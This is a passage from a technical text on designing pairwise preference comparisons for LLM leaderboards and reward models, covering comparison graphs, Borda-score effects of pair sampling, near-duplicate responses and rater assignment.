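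Still, it makes sense to put more comparisons on a link that connects two groups. In the 900-comparison example, using 180 comparisons for the joining pair instead of 43 reduces the largest standard error from 71 to 58 points. Assigning models to the groups at random also helps, because if one group contained all the strong models, the joining comparison would be lopsided. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that the bounds of Shah and colleagues allow for such unlucky assignments.

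Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error of each pair separately. With probability at least 1 − 1/m², the error in every score difference is at most a constant times

√(R × log m) + (log m)² / λ,

where R is the effective resistance between the two candidates and λ is the spectral gap. The result holds for large graphs if the range of true scores is limited and λ grows faster than (log m)². Earlier bounds of this kind required candidates to have similar numbers of opponents, or relied on conditions that are hard to check.

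The first term describes random error. The second allows for a bias that arises because win probabilities are not a straight-line function of the scores. In one of the paper's examples, one model is better than 2,046 others and a second is worse than all of them. Raters compare each of these two models L times with each of the others and make no other comparisons. If L is 50, the fit exaggerates the difference between the two models by 0.015 on average, with a random error of about 0.009. Adding more opponents would reduce the random error but not the bias. A bias of 0.015 is less than three Elo points, so it matters only if a leaderboard reports very narrow error margins.

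Han and colleagues also applied their theory to the schedule of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, using simulated match results. The schedule includes 1,076 players but only 11% of the possible pairs. The standard error of a score difference ranged from about 0.10 to 0.64. They checked the 95% confidence intervals for nine pairs, including four whose players had never faced each other, and the intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. A well-connected graph can therefore give reliable error margins even for pairs that nobody has compared.

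### Choosing pairs at random

Picking pairs at random is the simplest way to avoid a badly shaped graph. If a designer has ten models and draws a random pair for each of the 900 comparisons, most pairs get between 16 and 24 comparisons, and the standard errors stay close to the 0.20 of the complete design.

With many candidates, raters can cover only some of the pairs, and the comparison graph may be disconnected. Suppose the designer includes each possible pair of the m candidates with probability p. A large graph is very likely to be connected if p is clearly above (log m)/m, and very likely to be disconnected if p is clearly below it. At this threshold, each candidate has about log m opponents on average, or 4.6 for 100 candidates and 6.9 for 1,000.

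At the threshold, a graph of 100 candidates is connected only about 40% of the time. When it isn't, usually one or more candidates have no opponents. With twice as many pairs, the graph is connected about 99% of the time. Fang and colleagues report that the standard fit gives accurate scores for all candidates once p exceeds a constant multiple of (log m)/m. Han and colleagues show that the scores are still accurate in large graphs when some pairs are more likely to be compared than others, as long as every pair has a probability well above (log m)²/m.

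A designer can avoid a disconnected comparison graph by arranging the candidates in a ring in random order, comparing neighbours, then repeating this with a new random order. Each ring connects the whole graph and gives every candidate two opponents. Three rings give nearly every candidate six different opponents and are very unlikely to leave any weakly connected groups.

### Comparing the designs

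| Design | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 candidates | A small budget runs out before raters have covered all pairs |
| Random pairs | Somewhat more than log m opponents per candidate | Some candidates get few comparisons or none |
| Star | Only m − 1 pairs, but about twice as many comparisons as a complete design for the same precision | The central candidate is much better or worse than the others, or becomes unavailable |
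| Balanced incomplete blocks | Raters must read and rank several candidates at a time | No suitable set of blocks exists, or missing rankings upset the balance |
| Adaptive | The designer must process results during collection | Unlucky early results send later comparisons to the wrong pairs |

Comparing every model with the same baseline creates a star-shaped comparison graph. This is convenient, but the baseline has to be about as good as the other models. If it loses 90% of its comparisons, the standard error of the Elo difference between two of the other models rises from 49 to 82 points in the 900-comparison example.

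In a balanced incomplete block design, each rater ranks a small group of candidates called a block. All candidates appear equally often, and so do all pairs. For example, 15 blocks of four can cover ten models so that each pair appears in two blocks.

A ranking of four candidates contains six pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking must place A above C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a ranking of four equally good candidates provides as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons. If 150 raters each rank one block, the standard error is 0.25. Software that treats the rankings as 900 independent comparisons would report 0.20.

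Blocks can still save work. With 240 rankings of four answers, the standard error is about 0.20, and raters read 960 answers, compared with 1,800 for 900 separate comparisons. But ranking four answers may take more effort than reading them in pairs. In a similar model where raters choose the best item in a block, Shah and colleagues prove that block size changes the error only by a constant factor. They also cite a recommendation to show people no more than seven options at a time.

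An adaptive design is useful if the designer cares most about the top of the ranking. Suppose the designer in the 900-comparison example uses 450 comparisons for a complete design, then divides the rest among the three models that appear to be best. The standard error of the difference between any two of these three falls to 0.12, or 21 Elo points, from 35 points. It rises to 49 points for two models outside the top three.

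If the best model has bad luck in the first 450 comparisons, it may miss the second round and be unable to recover, like a Polis comment with a bad start. The error bounds above also assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier results, but here it does. Reserving some comparisons for random pairs reduces both problems.

Many adaptive systems match candidates with similar scores, because close matches provide the most information. If the scores must be too close, the graph begins to resemble a chain. Chen studied graphs in which m candidates stand in a line and raters compare only those within r places of each other. The error bound for distant pairs contains the factor √(m/r² + 1). With 100 candidates, this is about 10 if raters compare only neighbours, but 1.4 if they compare candidates up to ten places apart. Matching within about √m places therefore loses little precision.

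### Adding a new candidate

A new candidate needs at least one win and at least one loss against candidates that already have finite scores. This is enough to satisfy Ford's condition, but a precise score takes many more comparisons. Han and colleagues prove that if raters compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the effective resistance between two candidates is close to

1/d₁ + 1/d₂,

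where d₁ and d₂ are their numbers of comparisons. The candidate with fewer comparisons contributes most of the error. If a newcomer has 50 comparisons and an established model has 5,000, then 99% of the variance comes from the newcomer, so further comparisons among established models would hardly help.

Suppose an eleventh model joins the complete design with ten models and 900 comparisons. The table shows the standard error of the difference between its score and each existing model's score if its comparisons are spread evenly over all ten.

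| Comparisons with the new model | Standard error | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 54 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 42 |
| 170 | 0.20 | 35 |

The newcomer needs about 170 comparisons to match the precision of the existing scores. If it has 100 comparisons, all against one opponent, the standard error of the score difference is 35 points for that opponent but 49 for each of the other nine. The newcomer then also has only one link to the graph, so any fault in those comparisons affects its position relative to every other model.

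A new model that is much better than the existing ones needs more comparisons. If it wins 95% of the time, each comparison provides only about a fifth as much information as one between evenly matched models. It also has a 36% chance of winning all of its first 20 comparisons, which would leave it without a finite score. A sensible approach is therefore to start with a few opponents of different strengths, then concentrate on those closest to the new model's level.

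Cattelan points out that pairwise comparisons from two studies can be combined only if the studies share at least one candidate. Suppose two leaderboards each have ten models and 900 comparisons in a complete design, and share one model. The effective resistance between an unshared model on one and an unshared model on the other is 0.01 + 0.01, so the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.28. Sharing more models adds routes between the leaderboards and lowers the error. Combining the data works only if a shared model has the same score in both studies, which may not be true if their prompts or raters differ.

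If two studies share no candidates but both collected numerical ratings, the ratings could link them, though people may use the scale differently in each study. Ratings also tend to be noisier than comparisons. In seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues asked some workers for comparisons and others for numbers. When workers judged the areas of circles, 17% of the orderings implied by the numbers were wrong, compared with 6% of the direct comparisons. Comparisons had fewer errors or disagreements in every task except the one on advertising taglines, and they took less time in all seven. It is therefore usually safer to include a few of the same candidates in both studies from the start.

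## How the choice of pairs changes the result when raters disagree

If one score per response explains all raters' choices, the choice of pairs affects only how precise the estimated scores are. When raters disagree, the choice of pairs also affects the values that the estimated scores converge to as labels accumulate. Two teams could collect unlimited labels from the same population on the same responses and still reach opposite rankings because they showed the pairs in different proportions.

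### What a Bradley–Terry fit measures

Suppose a designer draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution D, and the model can give every response any score. Let P(y beats z) be the population's win rate, with 1/2 for a response against itself. With unlimited labels, the fit maximises

Σ_y Σ_z D(y) × D(z) × P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative for r(y) to zero and dividing by D(y) gives

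Σ_z D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y beats z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score against opponents drawn from D. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y against the same opponents. This average depends on y only through r(y) and rises whenever r(y) rises, so the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for preference training in which all pairs appear equally often. It adds a small ridge penalty, which doesn't change the order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Zermelo assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the proof above doesn't need that assumption.

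The proof also does not depend on why the choices conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Raters looked for the more helpful response in one part of Anthropic's HH data and the more harmless one in another. A reward model trained on both parts combines the two goals by average win rate, although nobody chose that rule.

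Borda scores favour responses that do fairly well against every alternative. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of raters who judge summaries. The first group gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The medium summary has the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for the others), but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them, so it gets the highest fitted score.

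The proof requires the designer to draw the two responses independently. Otherwise, each response is compared with a different mix of responses, and average win rates no longer determine the order of the scores. Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on distortion in this setting.

### Frequent pairs count for more

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what the fit does for any choice of pairs. They prove that maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising

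Σ w(y, z) × KL(P(y beats z) ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z))),

where the sum runs over all pairs and w(y, z) is the share of comparisons that involve y and z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a true win rate p and a predicted one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each pair's term in the loss is zero if the predicted win rate is correct and grows as the prediction gets worse. The fit therefore picks the win rates closest to the true ones among those a Bradley–Terry model can produce, with errors on frequently compared pairs counting for more. If one set of scores can reproduce all the true win rates, every term is zero and how often each pair is compared doesn't affect the result. If no set can, the fit gives up accuracy on rare pairs to gain it on common ones.

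The choice of pairs can change the result a great deal, as in the cycle from the discussion of Nash learning, where 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A–B ten times as common as each other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| B over C | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| C over A | 60% | 50% | 46% |

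When each pair is compared equally often, all three responses get the same score. When A–B is compared more often than the other pairs, A comes first, C second and B last. B would come first if B–C were the most common pair, and C would come first if C–A were. The population of raters is the same in each case, so the winner depends only on how often each pair is compared.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result in a simulation with 16 items. They built one population that follows a Bradley–Terry model and another that doesn't, but whose closest Bradley–Terry model has the same scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the estimated scores approached those shared scores in both populations. The average error of the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first population, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second, because no set of scores can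 match the second population's win rates.

They also identify a way to collect data that a Bradley–Terry model is certain to fit. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from separate sources and are statistically independent, the model can reproduce all the win rates. Writing the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence.

Another common method is to sample N responses and pair the best with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the scores learned from such pairs depend on N and on the distribution that supplied the responses. If there is one underlying reward and the rejected response is drawn independently, the scores still have the right order. But the gaps between them change, and those gaps determine how far later training shifts the model.

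A poor fit can have causes other than disagreement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, using the model's own probabilities in place of scores from a separate reward model. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study a tiny model with one adjustable number and three responses, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1 for every rater. The model can raise the middle response's score only by lowering the best one's by the same amount. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, training raises the middle one's score because raters prefer it to the worst. The trained model then predicts that the middle response beats the best one 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. This example is extreme, since a real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it shows that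 pair frequencies can matter even when raters agree.

### A two-point change in sampling reverses a ranking

Shirali and colleagues show how little the sampling may have to change. Their example has two equal groups of raters and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

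Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and the population's win rate is the average of the two groups' win rates:

- Response 1 beats response 2 with probability [σ(5) + σ(−6)]/2 = (0.9933 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.4979.
- Response 1 beats response 3 with probability [σ(2) + σ(−1)]/2 = (0.8808 + 0.2689)/2 = 0.5749.
- Response 2 beats response 3 with probability [σ(−3) + σ(5)]/2 = (0.0474 + 0.9933)/2 = 0.5204.

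Response 2 narrowly beats response 1, but response 1 does better against response 3. The second group ranks response 1 only slightly below response 3 and still chooses it in 27% of comparisons between the two. The first group dislikes response 2 so much that they choose it over response 3 only 5% of the time.

Let s be the share of response 3 in the sampling, with the rest divided equally between the other two. When a response meets itself, it adds the same amount to both Borda scores, so

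Borda(1) − Borda(2) = (1 − s)/2 × (0.4979 − 0.5021) + s × (0.5749 − 0.5204) ≈ −0.00211 × (1 − s) + 0.0545 × s.

This is zero when s = 0.00211/(0.00211 + 0.0545), or about 0.037. Response 2 has the higher score when s is below that share, and response 1 does when s is above it.

| Share of response 3 | Borda score of response 1 | Borda score of response 2 | Higher fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | Response 2 |
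| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | Response 1 |
| One third | 52.4% | 50.7% | Response 1 |

Even unlimited data would not help, because the table already contains exact population values. More labels only increase confidence in whichever order the sampling produces. *AnyRank* (2026) describes similar false certainty in rankings of robot control policies. In its example, one policy scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The erratic policy wins 70% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry ranking places it higher, and more runs only increase confidence in this mistaken order.

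The change from 2% to 4% would hardly matter in practice, because the two responses are almost tied at both shares. At 2%, detecting which one is ahead would take about a million comparisons. Equal sampling has a larger effect, because the fit then puts response 1 ahead by about 0.07, although response 2 has the higher average reward and wins their direct comparison. With the β of 5 from the opening example, training would raise the odds of response 1 against response 2 by 40%.

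The ranking also depends on how consistently raters choose. If the same raters were half as sensitive to differences in reward, response 2 would rank first under equal sampling.

### A test on survey questions

To find out how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated from the survey data how much each group of participants valued each option. They calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions, all of which gave every option some chance of appearing.

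Sampling the options unequally could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the questions whose ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough. With four options, that is like raising one option's share from 25% to just under 48%.

For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When all pairs of answers are sampled equally, the third answer has the highest Borda score, although Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning all rank it second or third. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling to different pairs is enough to change which answer has the highest Borda score.

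Participants in these surveys picked one answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the win rates come from a model of their choices. The 20% is the share of questions for which at least one sampling distribution changes the ranking, so a typical dataset would get fewer rankings wrong. Survey options differ clearly from one another, whereas a language model often produces several versions of the same answer.

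### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a paraphrase of a response has the same effect as showing that response more often. In a new population rating the same three responses (secular A, religious B and practical C), 55% of raters rank them A, B, C; 10% rank them A, C, B; and 35% rank them B, C, A. The designer compares every pair equally often, then adds a second version of C that raters like exactly as much as the first.

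| Candidates | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of each version of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 65% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| A, B and two versions of C | 65% | 71.7% | 31.7% |

In both cases 65% of raters like A best, but adding a paraphrase of C moves B into first place. This happens because B beats C 90% of the time and is now compared with two versions of it.

Voting theorists call such copies clones and have long known that the Borda rule is sensitive to them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend the idea to nearly identical responses. They require that, for any small limit chosen in advance, adding a close enough copy of a response changes the learned scores by no more than that limit. They prove that the standard fit does not meet this requirement.

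The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many other candidates. It treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A candidate's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two candidates' weights.

For example, suppose the space is a unit square with three candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third candidate is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the third candidate's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, which is close to the 0.375 that the third candidate had alone, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with the paraphrase, if the two versions of C share the weight of one response,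 A returns to first place.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance at first, and to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average scores. The test used one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers point out that it doesn't show how common the problem is in real data.

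The remedy also depends on how the designer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured the straight-line distance between the lists. Their guarantee assumes that nearby responses have similar value to every rater. But "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" may lie very close together, and the method would then weight them as near-copies. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between responses matter, rather than look for duplicates. Halpern and colleagues add that the result depends on the boundaries of the space, since the weights measure volumes within it.

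The weighted method also assumes that raters have compared every pair many times, but most responses in training data appear in a single comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one candidate. Nash learning is unaffected by exact copies, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change its result too.

### Reweighting by inverse frequency

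If some pairs are too common for reasons that have nothing to do with the raters, a designer can correct for this after collection by weighting each comparison by its pair's intended share of the data divided by the pair's actual share. If all pairs should count equally, the weight is inversely proportional to the pair's frequency. In the cycle with ten times as many A–B comparisons, each A–B comparison gets a tenth of the weight of any other comparison, and the three scores become equal again.

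*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies such weights to votes from Arena. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the same target by resampling votes. For each model, it picks an opponent uniformly at random from the list, then draws one of the recorded votes between the two.

This separates what the designer wants to measure from how the data came about. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define the target as a function of the win rates alone. It can be the Borda score, a Bradley–Terry projection or another ranking rule. The chance of showing each pair then affects only the estimation. Their method requires two conditions:

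- Every pair has some chance of appearing with every kind of prompt.
- For a given prompt, whether the data include a judgement on a pair is unrelated to what the judgement would be.

The second condition fails when users skip pairs on which they have only a slight preference. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer A to B and 30% strongly prefer B. If half of those who prefer A don't vote, A's recorded win rate is 35/65, or 54%. Giving the pair more or less weight doesn't change that figure.

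Reweighting also makes the scores less precise. Suppose the cycle data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair. With equal weights for all pairs, the standard error of A's Borda score is 2.6 percentage points, because half of the score comes from the 100 comparisons with C. Spreading the 1,200 comparisons evenly across the pairs would have reduced the standard error to 1.7 points. After reweighting, the data estimate A's score about as precisely as 545 evenly spread comparisons would.

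If raters never saw a pair, there are no votes to reweight. The Bradley–Terry model will still predict a win rate for it, but that figure can be badly wrong, like the 78% for A against C in the opening example. A designer can avoid this by giving every pair a minimum chance of appearing and storing the pair's actual chance with each vote. An adaptive design changes these chances during collection, so the stored value must be the one that applied when the pair was chosen.

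Even with inverse-frequency weights, the result still depends on the list of candidates. In the paraphrase example, every pair was equally common both before and after the designer added the paraphrase, so these weights would have changed nothing, but first place moved from A to B. A designer who reports Borda scores should therefore also report the candidates and the pair distribution. For a reward model, one natural choice is to weight opponents by how often the language model produces them. Paraphrases then count only as often as they occur, but the target scores change as training changes the language model.

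### The defence of one label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that preference training works well in practice, despite implementing a rule with such weaknesses, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Their theorem assumes that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. The fit therefore follows the Copeland rule. A response that beats all the others in the data gets the highest score, and if the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

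The theorem holds for the recorded labels, which may differ from what the population prefers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to each of eight others, and a different rater judges each pair. The chance that A wins all eight comparisons is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. A response's average number of wins equals the sum of its win rates, so ranking responses by average wins again gives the Borda order.

A reward model can learn win rates between 0 and 1 even when each pair has only one label, because it shares its weights across prompts. It may be trained on thousands of single labels comparing secular and religious answers to similar questions about grief. If 60% of those labels favour the secular answer, the model learns to predict a win rate close to 60% for it, much as if many raters had judged the same pair.

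The assumption also matches few real data sets. HH has only two responses per prompt, so no ranking conflict can arise within a prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference and CoVal contain several judgements of the same pair. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks all of them, the theorem guarantees only that the fit reproduces that person's ranking. Xiao and colleagues also mention a counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues (2020), in which a fit fails to follow the majority because raters compare some pairs more often than others.

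Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of keeping costs low. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing the labels with a single majority vote before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent training pipelines already do this. Each pair then counts once, no matter how many times raters compared it. In the example with two groups and three responses, response 2 beats both others by majority, so it comes first regardless of the share of response 3.

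However, response 2 beats response 1 by only 50.2% to 49.8%, and a designer would need over 200,000 independent raters to be confident of that majority. With fewer, the ranking could change from one sample to the next. A majority vote also treats this near-tie the same as a 99% majority, and its result still depends on which candidates are listed. In the cycle of A, B and C, each response has one majority win. If the designer adds a second version of C, B beats both versions and ranks first.

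## Which raters judge which outputs

Preference data can give the wrong result when different kinds of people judge different pairs, even if every pair appears equally often. Suppose half of all raters rank three responses a ≻ b ≻ c and the other half rank them c ≻ b ≻ a. Every pairwise win rate across all raters is 50%, so the three responses tie. But if a designer shows a and b only to the first group, and b and c only to the second, b loses every comparison.

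| Pair | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | chooses a | would choose b, but never sees the pair |
| b and c | would choose b, but never sees the pair | chooses c |

Response b loses every comparison, but it would win every one if the two groups swapped pairs. Collecting more labels would not change either result, and neither would reweighting the pairs, since the two pairs are already equally common.

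A milder imbalance causes a smaller error. If the first group makes up 60% of the raters who compare a with b, and the second group makes up 60% of those who compare b with c, then b wins 40% of its comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit puts b's score 0.41 below those of the other two responses, or about 70 Elo points.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. Judgements are missing completely at random if every rater is equally likely to judge every pair. They are missing at random if, among raters with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of judging a pair does not depend on which response the rater would choose. They are missing not at random if, even among those raters, the chance does depend on which response the rater would choose.

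The same gaps can be missing at random or missing not at random, depending on what the designer records. In the example, the judgements are missing at random if the data include each rater's group and missing not at random otherwise.

Recording each rater's group is still not enough to recover the tie, because nobody in the first group compared b with c. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore also requires overlap, which means that raters with any given characteristics must have some chance of seeing every prompt and pair of responses.

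### How raters end up with different outputs

Raters often judge different outputs because they write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to favor jargon, although other users would have rated the same answers lower.

Participants in PRISM chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and that people in the United States asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. About 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, roughly ten times as many as would be expected by chance.

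Language also separates raters. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' answers reflected more traditional values in Hindi than in English, so Hindi-speaking raters may see answers that differ in values as well as wording. Platforms that send medical or programming questions to specialists deliberately divide raters in a similar way. Specialists catch more errors, but their other preferences also affect the scores for those topics.

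Some judgements go missing during collection. Users may skip pairs on which they have only a slight preference. PRISM's interface dropped any response that took longer than 30 seconds, so slow models could lose ratings on the prompts that took them longest.

Raters who leave can make the data steadily less representative. *Whose Preferences?*, from the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describes an AI assistant for academic peer reviewers that collects more data from its most productive users, who tend to be senior researchers with time to write long reviews. Junior reviewers get worse help, so they use the assistant less and supply less data, which makes the help even worse. In the chapter's simple model of this loop, a 10% initial advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds.

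A rater's condition may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions could distort a person's labels during a session. If every rater saw the items in the same order, only tired raters would judge the late ones, so randomising the order for each rater makes sense.

### An unrepresentative pool

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some comparisons concern the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and most customers prefer other content. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

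Randomly assigning the comparisons among these customers would not help, because the customers differ from the students the chatbot should serve. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes but only half of students do, and each group always prefers the response that suits it. The response about the grant then has a win rate of 20% among customers and 50% among students.

Weighting each low-income customer four times as heavily as a high-income one corrects the win rate if low-income customers have the same preferences as other low-income students. The corrected result is still only a tie, because win rates don't measure how much more one group has to lose.

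### Assigning items at random

Random assignment makes the raters of each pair a random sample of the whole pool, even in characteristics nobody recorded. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each of 15,000 participants judged 20 prompts chosen at random from a set of 60. About 5,000 people therefore judged each prompt, and about 1,600 judged both of any two prompts.

With fewer raters, chance can leave the groups unbalanced. If a designer draws 100 raters from a pool with two equal groups, the first group's share typically varies by about five percentage points. Drawing 50 from each group removes this variation.

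Random assignment assumes that raters complete what they receive. It also prevents them from choosing their own prompts, though a designer can collect prompts from real users and have other people rate the responses. Some raters will then judge questions they know little about, such as whether a drug dose is correct. Assigning medical prompts at random among doctors avoids this, but the data then describe only doctors' preferences.

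### Anchor items and overlap

An anchor is an item that every rater judges, even if they have no other items in common. Comparing ratings of the anchors shows whether groups that see different items also have different tastes.

Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another choose the secular response in an anchor about grief. The difference in log-odds is log(7/3) − 0, or 0.85. If only the second group judged a similar pair and split evenly, adding 0.85 to its log-odds gives a prediction that 70% of the first group would choose the secular response.

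This assumes that the groups differ by the same amount on both items. That is reasonable if both are questions about grief, but not if one is about code, so the anchors have to cover the main topics on which the groups may disagree. A single anchor also gives an imprecise estimate, because with 100 raters in each group, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

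Anchors can work across languages if the texts are the same. Zhang and colleagues had professional translators prepare the 60 prompts and their responses for all five countries.

In the opening example, an anchor would reveal the disagreement but would not supply the missing judgements. If both groups also compared a with c, the first would choose a and the second would choose c, but the first group's preference between b and c would still be unknown. Only members of that group can provide it, so every group has to judge some pairs of every kind.

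*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two data sets. In one, 123 US raters all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from their having rated different conversations. But at the median time of two minutes per conversation, rating all 350 takes about 12 hours per rater.

Complete overlap is impossible for open-ended text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a limited number of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, determine people's judgements, so raters only need to cover the combinations of features. Their approach fails when two features always occur together. For example, if every answer about work is formal and every other answer is casual, no model can separate a preference for formality from the effect of the topic.

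Some overlap between raters occurs without planning. Kirk and colleagues grouped similar PRISM prompts and found that 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants who asked the same question still preferred different answers, so their choice of topics does not explain all the disagreement.

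### Weighting by the chance of seeing an item

If the groups overlap but unevenly, a designer can weight each judgement by one divided by the rater's chance of seeing the item. Suppose 1,000 raters from each group in the opening example are available, and the pair a–b goes to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

1. The first group supplies 800 votes for a, and the second supplies 200 votes for b. The unweighted win rate of a is 80%.
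2. Each vote from the first group gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each vote from the second gets 1/0.2 = 5.
3. The weighted totals are 1,000 for each response, so the win rate is 50%.

Here the weights correct for which raters judged a pair, not for how often the pair appeared. They are valid only if the judgements are missing at random, the groups overlap, and the designer knows each rater's chance of seeing the pair.

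As with pair weights, weighting the votes makes the estimate less precise. If opinions also vary within each group, these 1,000 votes measure the win rate about as precisely as 640 evenly assigned ones. If the pair goes to 99% of the first group and 1% of the second, the equivalent number falls to about 40, because ten people represent half the population.

Raters who label more comparisons also have more influence unless the designer corrects for it. If ten people make 100 comparisons each and 90 people make ten each, the first ten supply 53% of the labels. *Whose Preferences?* compares counting every label equally with giving every rater equal total weight, which reduces the bias towards prolific raters but makes the scores less precise.

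### Models with rater effects

A statistical model can also estimate how groups differ and then calculate the result for any mix of them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) did this for HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant held the same conversation with two of 28 anonymous models, then picked the better one or declared a tie.

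For each comparison, the model calculates an advantage

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (Δ_A − Δ_B) / √3.

Here θ is a model's general score, and Δ is the sum of adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The probabilities that A wins, the two tie and B wins are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν reflects how common ties are. The method pulls adjustments towards zero unless the data support them. It then averages them, weighting each group by its share of the census population.

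To see the effect of the last step, suppose age is the only adjustment and A and B have equal general scores. Younger raters add 0.3 to A's advantage, and older raters subtract 0.3. If 80% of the raters are young, A leads by 0.18 on average. If 40% of the population is young, B leads by 0.06 after the correction.

Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older.

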